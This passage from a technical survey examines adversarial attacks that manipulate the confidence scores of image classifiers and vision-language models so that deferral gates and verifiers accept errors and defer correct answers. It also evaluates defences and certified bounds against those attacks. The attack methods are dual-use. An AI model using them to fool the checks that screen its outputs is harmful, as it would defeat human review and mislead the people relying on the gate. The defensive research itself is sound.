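A milder attack is harder to detect. With a target confidence of 0.81 for willows, the ECE was 0.068, almost the same as before the attack. Confidence scores for willows also overlapped more with those for other images, which Rabanser and colleagues say makes the attack less useful. The attack could still work against a gate with a threshold of 0.9.

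The time the proof takes depends on the model. For the loan model, it took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or about an hour for the 9,000 cases in the test. For the age model, the estimated time was 333 seconds per photograph, or 18 days for 4,741 photographs.

The reference data must contain enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the group from the data, detection became steadily less reliable. An auditor who doesn't know the target should start with legally protected groups and groups that the gate defers unusually often, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each. The provider should commit to its model before it sees the reference data, because otherwise it could train the model to behave well on those cases. The audit is evidence about real applicants' scores only if the provider proves that those scores came from the committed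 model.

The labels may be the hardest part to obtain. To show that a lender's doubts about a group are unjustified, the auditor needs to know how often people in that group repay. A lender that keeps deferring their applications has few repayment records for them, so the auditor may have to get records from other lenders.

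## Making uncertainty scores harder to manipulate

Once a test shows that an attacker can change a score, developers can try to limit the damage. They would normally start with measures that don't alter the model, because retraining takes time and can lower accuracy.

### Recalibration

Temperature scaling, the simplest way to recalibrate a classifier, divides every logit by a single number, T. The developer chooses T so that the confidence scores fit the outcomes in held-out data. With two classes, logits that differ by 2.94 give a confidence of 0.95. A T of 1.5 reduces the difference to 1.96 and the confidence to 0.88. The predicted label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The method also takes almost no computing time.

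Obadinma and colleagues tested temperature scaling and other defences against their maximum miscalibration attack, which inverts the scores. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE on clean images | ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Splines | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| AAA | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
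| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images, but under attack the ECE was slightly worse than with no defence. The undefended model was a little overconfident, so the temperature was probably above 1 and lowered the scores, when the attack had already made the scores of correct predictions far too low. Temperature scaling also cannot repair an inverted ranking, because it applies the same temperature to every input.

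The spline method, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to observed accuracy, had the best ECE on clean images and the worst under attack. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, its ECE under attack was much better, at 0.104 compared with 0.397 without a defence. Developers therefore can't assume that a result on one dataset will hold on another.

AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) changes the scores a model returns to mislead attackers who search by querying it. Its expected calibration error (ECE) under attack is low, but the test used this kind of attacker. A transfer attack computes perturbations on a substitute model and doesn't need the returned scores, so a tester should also try one before relying on AAA.

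### Compression scaling and the gate

Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling specifically for these attacks. When the attacked model is accurate, most of the rise in ECE comes from correct predictions whose confidence has fallen. Compression scaling divides the confidence range into equal bins and moves each bin into a higher, narrower range. It lowered ECE under attack from 0.606 to 0.218 and was the strongest defence overall in their tests.

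However, a defence can lower the ECE without making the gate work better. Suppose again that an inversion attack leaves a model's correct predictions, 88% of the total, at a confidence of 0.5 and raises the wrong ones to 1, for an ECE of 0.56. If the defence replaces each confidence *c* with 0.8 + 0.2*c*, correct predictions move to 0.9 and wrong ones stay at 1, so the ECE falls to 0.88 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.208. Both ECEs are close to the measured ones. But every wrong prediction still ranks above every correct one, so the AUROC is still 0. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 accepts only the errors, and one with a threshold of 0.75 accepts everything.

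This holds for any version of compression scaling that keeps the bins in order. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 on the new scores accepts the same predictions as a threshold of 0.5 on the old ones, so the developer could get the same gate by keeping the old scores and lowering the threshold. Obadinma and colleagues report only calibration measures for their defences. On that evidence, compression scaling improves measured calibration but doesn't protect a gate from inversion.

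### Recompressing or smoothing the image

Another option that takes little compute is to alter the image before the model reads it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that saving attacked images as JPEG files at quality 50 removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move the confidence scores of vision-language models. An attacker who could originally move a score by 0.6 could still move it by 0.2 to 0.45. The recompression has to happen on a server the attacker doesn't control, and it discards image detail that the model might need.

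Randomised smoothing adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages the scores. On the few combinations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried, it seemed to withstand perturbations made for the unsmoothed model, but it failed when the attacker accounted for the noise by averaging over eight noisy copies at each step of the search. A tester should therefore build the recompression or smoothing into the attack, rather than only apply it to attack images made for the undefended model.

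### Three findings on adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model itself. It greatly increases training time because every batch of examples requires a search for harmful perturbations. Researchers disagree about how much it protects uncertainty scores.

Galil and El-Yaniv found that AdvProp, a form of adversarial training intended to improve accuracy on ordinary images, gave little protection against their white-box inversion attack. They compared a standard EfficientNetB0 network with one trained by AdvProp. The table gives the AURC after the attack, multiplied by 1,000.

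| Perturbation budget | Standard network | AdvProp network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |

At the largest budget, AdvProp made no useful difference. Its AURC was slightly higher than the standard network's, but its accuracy was also lower, at 76.6% compared with 77.7%. Both AURCs were close to the worst possible values, about 558 for the standard network and 574 for the AdvProp one, so the attack almost completely inverted both rankings.

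At a budget of 0.0005, the standard network's scores were worse than a random ranking (AURC 223), while the AdvProp network's were still much better than random. Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that there was no significant gain, which fits the result at the largest budget but understates the one at 0.0005. They suspected that adversarial training focuses on large perturbations that cross the decision boundary, and suggested training on their own attack or on smaller perturbations.

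Obadinma and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training gave partial protection. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the ResNet-50's ECE under attack from 0.606 to 0.431, but it also lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 79.0%, which leaves about 91 more errors per 1,000 images for the gate to catch. The tradeoff was much better on traffic signs, where ECE under attack fell from 0.419 to 0.160 and accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

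They also tried something close to Galil and El-Yaniv's suggestion, training on perturbations that change confidence but preserve the label. This protected the ResNet-50 less than ordinary adversarial training did on all three datasets. The white-box search that generated the training examples was much weaker than the black-box attack they used for testing, which may explain the result. The idea might still work with a better search.

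### The argument that adversarial training narrows the span

Ledda and colleagues make the strongest case for adversarial training in their 2025 journal article, arguing that it narrows the uncertainty span. They also correct their preprint, which had swapped the formulas for overconfidence and underconfidence attacks.

The argument considers two classes, A and B, and unlimited training data:

1. Take an input that occurs many times in the data, and let *z* be the share of its copies with the label A.
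2. Let α be the probability that the model gives to A. Ordinary training minimises −z log α − (1 − z) log(1 − α). The minimum is at α = z, so the model is calibrated.
3. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of the correct label by an amount β. The loss becomes −z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β).
4. Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), which is closer to one half than *z* is.

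For example, if 90% of the copies are A and β is 0.2, the model gives A a probability of 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74. Adversarial training has made it underconfident, with an entropy of 0.57 on the unaltered input, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary model.

The proof ends there, but Ledda and colleagues give two further, informal arguments for the narrower span. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so a model that keeps inputs from reaching the boundary limits how far an underconfidence attack can raise entropy. And if entropy starts higher, an overconfidence attack must lower it more to reach any given low value.

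### Testing the assumptions

The formula in step 4 requires β to be below one half, because otherwise α − β and 1 − α − β can't both be positive. It also requires the same input to carry both labels. If every copy is labelled A, the loss is −log(α − β), which falls as α rises, so training pushes α to 1, whereas the formula gives 1 − β. Since people agree on the label of most CIFAR-10 images, the argument doesn't explain why a model should be underconfident on them.

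Higher entropy also does not guarantee a narrower span. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower the probability of A by β, with the probability capped at 1, on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained model.

| | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| *z* = 0.9, β = 0.2: range of probabilities | 0.70 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| Entropy span | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| *z* = 0.99, β = 0.05: range of probabilities | 0.94 to 1 | 0.891 to 0.991 |
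| Entropy span | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Adversarial training narrows the span in the first case but widens it in the second. In the second case, the ordinary model starts at 0.99, so the attacker has almost no room to raise its confidence. Adversarial training lowers the starting point to 0.941, which gives the attacker more room. To narrow the span reliably, training must also reduce β, the distance the attacker can move the probability. Adversarial training aims to reduce β and plausibly does, but the proof treats β as given.

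With more than two classes, the link between entropy and the decision boundary weakens too. If a ten-class model splits its probability equally between two classes, the image is on the boundary and the entropy is 0.69. If the model gives its top class 0.109 and each of the others 0.099, the entropy is close to the maximum of 2.30, but the image hasn't crossed the boundary. An attacker could therefore raise a model's uncertainty a lot even if the model resists changes of label. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is limited to two classes and treat it as a guide for experiments.

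### What the 23 models did

The experiments used 15 CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist misclassification attacks. The average entropy span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, out of a possible 2.30 and excluding the model with the unreliable result, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, out of a possible 6.91. All 23 classifiers had adversarial training, so these figures can't be used to measure how much it narrowed the span.

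Only the segmentation test included an undefended model. With a budget of 8/255, that model had an average span of 2.64, close to the maximum of 3.04, compared with 0.25 for an adversarially trained model. The two networks had different architectures, so training may not explain the whole difference, but a tenfold gap is good evidence that adversarial training helps.

The drawback is that 21 of the 23 classifiers were underconfident on clean images. The most extreme, Addepalli2022Efficient_RN18, had an accuracy of 86% and a signed ECE of 0.39, so its average confidence was about 47%. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 would probably defer most of its predictions even with no attacker present. An overconfidence attack improved the model's calibration, lowering its signed ECE to 0.29. Only nine of the 23 models became overconfident under this attack, partly because most had started out so underconfident.

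That model had the narrowest reliable span on CIFAR-10, although it ranked 13th of the 15 for resistance to misclassification. Xu2023Exploring_WRN-28-10 had the widest span and ranked eighth. A developer therefore can't use leaderboard rank to choose a model for its uncertainty scores.

A narrow span can also come from flat scores. Suppose an attack can move a two-class model's logit gap from 0 to 2, which moves its confidence from 0.50 to 0.88 and gives an entropy span of 0.33. Dividing all the logits by 4 reduces the span to 0.03. But if the developer adjusts the gate's threshold to match, the gate makes the same decisions as it did with the original logits, with or without the attack. This effect may partly explain the narrow spans of some of the models with high clean entropy. To compare models fairly, a tester should recalibrate each one on clean data, measure the span again and report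 the AUROC under attack.

Ledda and colleagues did measure AUROC when they tested six of the models on unfamiliar images. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes, then attacked the unfamiliar images to lower their uncertainty, with a budget of 8/255. On five models, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68, so the scores still separated the two groups, but much less well. The sixth model, Xu2023Exploring_WRN-28-10, had the highest AUROC before the attack, but it fell from 0.840 to 0.348. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, the same model's AUROC fell only from 0.943 to 0.914, so that test alone would not have revealed the weakness.

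### Reconciling the findings

The three papers tested different kinds of training with different attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv measured ranking after an inversion attack, Obadinma and colleagues measured calibration, and Ledda and colleagues mostly measured how much the entropy changed. AdvProp's protection was gone by a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 steps in an 8-bit image, whereas most of the RobustBench models kept some resistance at 8 steps. Together, the results suggest that adversarial training makes a score harder to move at small budgets, and that training designed to resist attacks extends this protection to larger budgets.

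Existing studies don't show whether adversarial training preserves the ranking of correct and wrong predictions under an inversion attack. Obadinma and colleagues came closest, by running their inversion attack on three RobustBench models trained on CIFAR-100. The attack raised ECE from 0.137–0.190 to 0.209–0.248, so the models were badly calibrated even before it, and their accuracy was only 62% to 69%. The study didn't report the AUROC under attack, which would have answered the question. Until someone measures it for the model in use, a developer has reason to try adversarial training but not to assume that it keeps a gate working under an inversion attack.

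### Training a more robust probe

Retraining a large vision-language model takes a lot of compute, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried retraining only the probe that reads confidence from its hidden states. They adversarially trained probes for each of their twelve combinations of model and benchmark, using four settings for how heavily the training weighted resistance to the attack.

To succeed, a probe had to meet two conditions set before the tests. Its clean AUROC had to beat that of a score based only on how often each answer text is correct, and its attacked AUROC had to exceed 0.55. No probe met both. For Gemma on POPE, the weakest setting gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The setting that resisted best raised the attacked AUROC to 0.385, still below chance, and lowered the clean AUROC to 0.629. The probe that came closest to succeeding was for LLaVA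 on POPE, with 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack. Even with a less strict cutoff, an AUROC that close to chance would be little use to a gate.

They explain the trade-off by noting that a probe can't alter the hidden states, so it can become more robust only by ignoring the directions in which the attack moves them. If those directions also carry most of the information about errors, ignoring them makes the probe less informative. In the extreme case, a control score that didn't read the image was immune to any change in the image, but it was too weak to use.

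The trade-off applies to probes on a fixed model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not fine-tune the model's image encoder, though doing so might have changed how far the hidden states move under attack. They also don't rule out that a probe trained with more resources would succeed.

### Asking a second model

A developer can instead give the image, the question and the answer to a separately trained model, called a verifier, and ask it whether the answer is correct. This takes extra computation because the verifier must run on every case. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested twelve pairs of answering model and verifier, and gave the attacker increasing access to the verifier.

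| Attacker's access to the verifier | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None: images made to attack the answering model | 0.571 |
| Sees only the verifier's decisions | 0.601 |
| Sees its scores | 0.480 |
| White-box | 0.287 |

The attacker had no access to the verifier and had to rely on images perturbed for the answering model. Those images lowered the AUROC of the answering model's own confidence score to about 0.05, so the verifier was a real improvement. But the verifier's discrimination was weak even before the attack, and an AUROC of 0.571 is not far above chance.

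The figure rises to 0.601 when the attacker can see the verifier's decisions, but the two rows use different attacks. An attacker who sees the decisions can still use the images made for the answering model, so 0.571 is the safer estimate for both cases. When the attacker could see scores, the mean fell below chance. With white-box access it fell further, to 0.287, which understates the damage because it includes verifiers whose gradients the researchers could only approximate. On the nine pairs with exact gradients, the mean was 0.223.

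An attacker who saw only decisions could reverse the verifier's verdict in about half of cases. The attack mostly failed where the verifier had been most certain from the start. In the strongest pair, the scores that the attack couldn't push across the decision threshold started an average of 0.335 away from it, compared with 0.047 for those it could. The first reversal for that pair also took a median of 132 queries, compared with 52 to 63 for weaker verifiers. These results favour using a verifier that separates right from wrong answers well on clean data and limiting repeated queries with nearly identical images.

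The developer should also keep the verifier's scores private, although users who can see which answers the gate accepts will still learn something about its decisions. Hiding the scores won't help much if the verifier is a public model that the attacker can identify, because the attacker can download the weights and attack them directly.

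## Proving limits on how far uncertainty can be moved

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful change. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can push some quantity past a stated limit. Together, an attack and a certificate bound the true worst case. If an attack lowers a prediction's confidence from 0.90 to 0.75, and a certificate rules out anything below 0.61, then the lowest confidence an attacker could reach lies between 0.61 and 0.75. A loose limit doesn't show that the model is weak, because the proof may overestimate what an attacker can do.

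Existing certificates bound the confidence of a single prediction, the calibration error over a dataset, the coverage of prediction sets, or the confidence around unfamiliar inputs.

### Bounds on the confidence of one prediction

Many certificates rely on randomised smoothing. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, used it to bound confidence:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
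2. Run the classifier on each copy and average the probabilities for each class. The class with the highest average is the prediction, and that average, *p*, is the smoothed confidence.
3. Allow for sampling error. With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of failure, the allowance is about 0.006. With 1,000 copies, it is about 0.06.
4. Calculate the range that the smoothed confidence must stay in if the attacker changes the image by an L2 distance of at most R:

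Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) ≤ confidence(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The table gives the range for a smoothed confidence of 0.90 and a σ of 0.25, ignoring sampling error.

| Largest change R | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The bound holds because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions overlap. It assumes the worst classifier that fits the measured average, which gives the class a probability of 1 on one side of a straight boundary and 0 on the other. More noise narrows the range but also hides detail the classifier needs.

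Kumar and colleagues' second bound also uses the spread of the scores. Suppose every noisy copy gives the class a probability of 0.55. For a change of size σ, the first bound guarantees a confidence of only 0.19, because it allows for a classifier whose scores jump between 0 and 1. The second bound uses the fact that nearly all noisy copies score at least 0.55, so with 100,000 copies it guarantees 0.51.

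A certificate for the label doesn't limit how far the confidence can move. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) counts how many noisy copies of an image the classifier assigns to each class. If it labels at least 95% of them "cat" and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25, no change smaller than 0.41 can alter the label. But a copy counts the same whether the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Kumar and colleagues found very little correlation between an image's certified radius and its confidence.

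Kumar and colleagues' certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the gate has to use the smoothed confidence for the guarantee to hold. Their experiments tested only the lower bound, which limits underconfidence attacks. Stopping an overconfidence attack requires the upper bound. They acknowledge that neither bound makes the confidence accurate. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.95 may come with a guarantee that its confidence stays high.

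### Worst-case calibration over a dataset

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) combined such ranges to bound a model's calibration over a whole dataset. They wanted to guard against attacks like one they ran themselves, which raised an ImageNet classifier's calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472 with a budget of 2/255 and without changing any labels. They note that an attacker could also trigger a lender's calibration alarms this way, forcing it to withdraw a sound model.

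The worst Brier score is easy to calculate, because it occurs when each correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and each wrong one has the highest. The worst ECE is harder to find, because errors in the same bin can cancel. Suppose one bin holds a correct and a wrong prediction, and an attacker can move the confidence of each anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. To get the worst Brier score, the attacker moves the correct one to 0.6 and the wrong one to 0.8. The average confidence is then 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.2. Moving both to 0.8 raises the ECE to 0.3.

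Emde and colleagues therefore search numerically for the combination of confidences and bins with the highest ECE. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 models that came close to the best certified accuracy at each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose predicted label is correct and provably stays correct. The last column gives the better of two versions of calibration training, which fine-tunes a model on the changes that damage its calibration most.

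| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE, adversarial training | Worst ECE, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

Calibration training helped mainly at the larger radii, where the certified limits were too high to be reassuring. At a radius of 0.50, even the better model could have an ECE of 0.41 under attack. On ImageNet, the training improved results by only one or two percentage points.

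These ECE figures are not strict guarantees, because the search may miss the worst combination, which would make the reported limit too low. A tester who needs a strict limit can average the largest possible gap between confidence and outcome for each prediction. This method ignores cancellation, so in the two-prediction example it gives (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, twice the true maximum. The results also cover only predictions whose label is certified at that radius, so they leave out the inputs that are easiest to attack.

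### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

In the earlier example of conformal prediction, a label's score was one minus its probability. The 19 calibration scores ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the cutoff was 0.90. The score of a new case's true label is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions before, between and after those 19 scores. In 18 of them, it is no higher than the cutoff, so coverage is 90%.

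This argument requires the new case to come from the same source as the calibration cases, and an attack breaks that condition. Suppose an attacker can raise the true label's score by 0.10. The label then stays in the set only if its score started at 0.80 or below, which holds in 16 of the 20 positions, so coverage falls to 80%. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered coverage from 90% to about 30%.

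Raising the cutoff by as much as the attacker can raise a score restores coverage. In the example, the cutoff rises from 0.90 to 1.00, so every set contains every label. If the attacker could move the score by only 0.05, a cutoff of 0.95 would be enough, and the sets would still exclude labels with a probability below 0.05.

Gendler and colleagues used randomised smoothing to limit how far the scores can move. They average each label's score over noisy copies, apply Φ⁻¹, and raise the cutoff by R/σ. If R is half of σ, a cutoff of 0.90 on the averaged scores becomes 0.96, so the average probability a label needs to enter the set falls from 0.10 to 0.04.

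*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) identifies a gap in this guarantee. The proof assumes exact averages, but in practice they are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. Bounding the error separately for each calibration case doesn't work well. With 10,000 cases and a 99.9% chance that each bound holds, the chance that all hold is about 0.005% if the errors are independent.

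Yan and colleagues instead use the estimated average as the score itself, for both calibration and test cases. They need to allow for sampling error only when they compare a test image with its altered version. With 256 copies, the allowance is about 0.12. Adding this to a cutoff of 0.90 gives more than 1, so every label enters the set. Every label also entered the set in their experiments when they added the correction to Gendler and colleagues' method.

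To shrink the sets, they rescaled the scores so that few calibration scores fall near the cutoff. Raising the cutoff then lets in fewer extra labels. The table gives the average set sizes for a coverage guarantee of 90%. The CIFAR-100 result also uses a classifier they trained for this purpose, and the ImageNet result uses a tighter bound on the sampling error.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Radius | Earlier method, corrected | Yan and colleagues |
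|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.125 | 10 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.125 | 100 | 18.30 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 59.12 |

Using 4,096 copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.82. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) later presented a way to get small sets from fewer copies. Its method uses the share of noisy copies on which a label's score passes a threshold, instead of the average score. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 150 copies to keep the sets acceptably small, while earlier methods needed about 10,000.

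Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of noisy copies per image to one. They add noise once to each calibration and test image, then set the cutoff for a higher coverage than they need. To guarantee 90% when R is half of σ, they aim for 96.3%, because an attack of that size can't lower 96.3% coverage below 90%. Their method processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, while a method with similar set sizes needed 128 copies per image and almost six hours.

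The tradeoff for using one copy is a weaker guarantee. In the earlier methods, an input whose prediction set contains the true label before the attack still has it afterwards, while the one-copy method guarantees coverage only on average over the random noise. Its sets also vary more from run to run, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage.

Other methods use no noise. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose design limits how quickly their outputs can change. These methods need only one pass per image, but Zargarbashi and colleagues note that they work at radii about ten times smaller, such as 0.02 instead of 0.25.

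### Low confidence around unfamiliar inputs

The fourth kind of certificate applies to an image that belongs to none of the model's classes. It guarantees that the model's confidence stays below a limit on that image and every altered version within the budget. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite work on such guarantees by Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) and Meinke and colleagues (2022).

Interval bound propagation is one way to calculate such a limit. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose this shows that the raw output for "cat" must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and the output for "dog" between 0.1 and 0.5. The largest possible lead for "cat" is 0.7, which gives a confidence of 0.67, and the largest for "dog" is 0.3, which gives 0.57, so no attack within the budget can get the image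 past a gate with a threshold of 0.75. But the ranges tend to widen at every layer, and Kumar and colleagues note that such methods have had limited use on large images such as those in ImageNet.

A tester can turn these limits into a guaranteed minimum AUROC by comparing them with the model's confidence on familiar images. Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the limits for two unfamiliar ones are 0.67 and 0.50. The familiar image ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC can't fall below 0.83 if the attacker alters only the unfamiliar images. Low limits alone are not enough, because a model that is unsure about everything also has them. The limits apply only to the unfamiliar images the tester checked and don't cover mistakes on familiar classes.

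### The guarantee that a gate needs

A gate needs correct predictions to stay separable from wrong ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that neither robust conformal methods nor certificates for unfamiliar inputs guarantee this. They also tested the confidence scores of vision-language models against a condition that would guarantee separability, and none of the scores met it.

| Certificate | What it guarantees | What an attacker may still do |
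|---|---|---|
| Smoothed confidence | One prediction's confidence stays within a range | Reorder predictions whose ranges overlap |
| Calibration | ECE over a dataset stays below an approximate limit | Make all the scores equal |
| Robust prediction sets | Sets contain the true label at a chosen average rate | Enlarge the sets of easy inputs |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Confidence near a given unfamiliar input stays low | Reorder predictions on familiar classes |

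Prediction sets can keep their coverage guarantee while a gate that relies on them fails. Suppose a gate accepts only images whose set contains a single label. Of 1,000 images, 800 are easy and have one-label sets, all of them correct. The other 200 are hard and have four-label sets, half of which contain the true label. Coverage is 90%, and the gate accepts 800 images without an error. An attacker then expands the easy images' sets to four labels and cuts the hard images' sets to one, without removing any true label. Coverage is still 90%, but the gate now accepts only the 200 hard images, 100 of which have the wrong label.

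Gendler and colleagues' method rules out half of this attack. The set for an altered image always contains every label that the original image would have had under the ordinary, unraised cutoff, so hard images that had four labels under that cutoff keep at least four. But the attacker can still enlarge the easy images' sets to four labels. Set size then no longer distinguishes easy images from hard ones, and the gate accepts nothing, even though coverage stays at or above 90%. The attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) searches for changes that make the sets as large as possible.

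A tester can count how many easy images are safe from attacks that enlarge their label sets. The attacker can lower a label's smoothed score by at most R/σ, and the defender has already raised the cutoff by the same amount, so a label stays out of the set if its score started more than 2R/σ above the ordinary cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.90 and R at half of σ, the label's average probability must be below about 0.011. An image with one label in its set is safe if every other label meets this condition.

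Average set size can hide the problem. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare two methods on ImageNet. One gives half of the images a single label and the rest all 1,000 labels, while the other gives every image 100 labels. The second method has a much smaller average set size, but the first is more useful because its set sizes at least show which images the model can classify.

The ranges for smoothed confidence come closest to what a gate needs. A correct prediction with confidence *a* stays ahead of a wrong one with confidence *b* if

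Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b) > 2R/σ

With σ at 0.25, a correct prediction scored 0.95 stays above a wrong one scored 0.70 for any R below 0.14. The share of pairs of correct and wrong predictions that are guaranteed to keep this order at a given R is a lower bound on the AUROC.

The same ranges apply to a gate with a fixed threshold. If R is half of σ, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.963 guarantees that every accepted prediction had a confidence of at least 0.90 before any attack. It also prevents the attacker from getting a changed label accepted, because the new label would have needed an average probability of at least 0.90 on the original image, and would therefore already have been the prediction. But the gate defers more predictions even without an attack, and an underconfidence attack may still block any correct prediction that starts below 0.989. The higher threshold also does not address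 errors that already had high confidence.

### What the guarantees cost and assume

The certified budgets are small compared with those in most attack studies, though a tester can compare the two only after converting them to the same measure. On a 32 by 32 colour image, a budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, seven times a certified radius of 0.25. On a 224 by 224 colour image, it allows up to 12.2, almost 50 times that radius. A radius of 0.25 spread evenly over the larger image allows a change of only about a sixth of one 8-bit step per value, although it also covers larger changes to a few pixels.

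Computing time is the second obstacle. Kumar et al. and Emde et al. used 100,000 noisy copies per image. At a thousandth of a second per copy, one certificate would take 100 seconds. Even label certificates often need about 2,000 copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of this computation with a faster rule tuned on unlabelled images. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, this reduced the number of passes per image from 2,000 to 51, but the share of images certified fell from 70% to 56%. The method guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are both approved and given a changed label, and those inputs could all come from one class, which may be the one that matters most.

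The proofs also don't cover an attacker who goes beyond the stated change. A sticker, a blur or a slight rotation can easily exceed an L2 distance of 0.25. An attacker can also break the assumptions of conformal methods by choosing which inputs to submit. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 98% of easy images and 58% of hard ones, and 80% of images are easy. Average coverage is 90%, but an attacker who submits only hard images lowers it to 58% without altering any pixels.

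## Deciding how far people and automated systems may rely on the score

An attack on an uncertainty score does harm through the decisions that depend on the score. A gate may accept wrong answers, reviewers may receive more cases than they can check, and people may trust predictions they should have questioned.

### When a gate is better than no gate

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability *q*, and its gate accepts a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The accuracy among accepted answers is

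accepted accuracy = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The gate is useful only if this is higher than *q*, the accuracy of accepting everything. This condition simplifies to a > qa + (1 − q)b. The right-hand side is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, so the condition holds exactly when *a* is greater than *b*, whatever the model's accuracy.

The table applies this to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 80% of the time.

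| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers accepted (*a*) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted (*b*) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Correct answers accepted | 720 | 240 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 160 |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 97.3% | 60% |
| Accuracy among deferred answers | 30.8% | 93.3% |

After the attack, the accepted answers are less accurate than the model's answers overall, and reviewers check 600 deferred answers, of which 560 were already right. The gate still stops 40 of the 200 errors, so if the reviewers make no mistakes, the system makes fewer errors than it would without review. But sending the reviewers 600 randomly chosen answers would stop about 120 errors.

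Most operators need a particular accuracy, so it isn't enough for a gate to do better than no gate. If a gate accepts a fraction *a* of correct answers and *b* of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*b*. Raising accuracy from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 95% (19 to 1) therefore requires *a* to be at least 4.75 times *b*. A gate that accepts 30% of correct answers during an attack could then accept at most 6.3% of wrong ones.

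### A simulated gate under attack

Khanmohammadi and colleagues simulated a gate for their vision-language models. It used FULL, the score that combines several others, with a fixed threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. They tested the gate with images perturbed to attack token probability (the transferred attack) and with a direct attack on FULL.

The worst result under the transferred attack came from InternVL on POPE's yes-or-no questions. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. On such a set, accuracy below 50% means the gate accepts a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. The gate was weak even before the attack. If it accepted 10% of wrong answers and reached 74.4% accuracy, it accepted only about 29% of correct ones.

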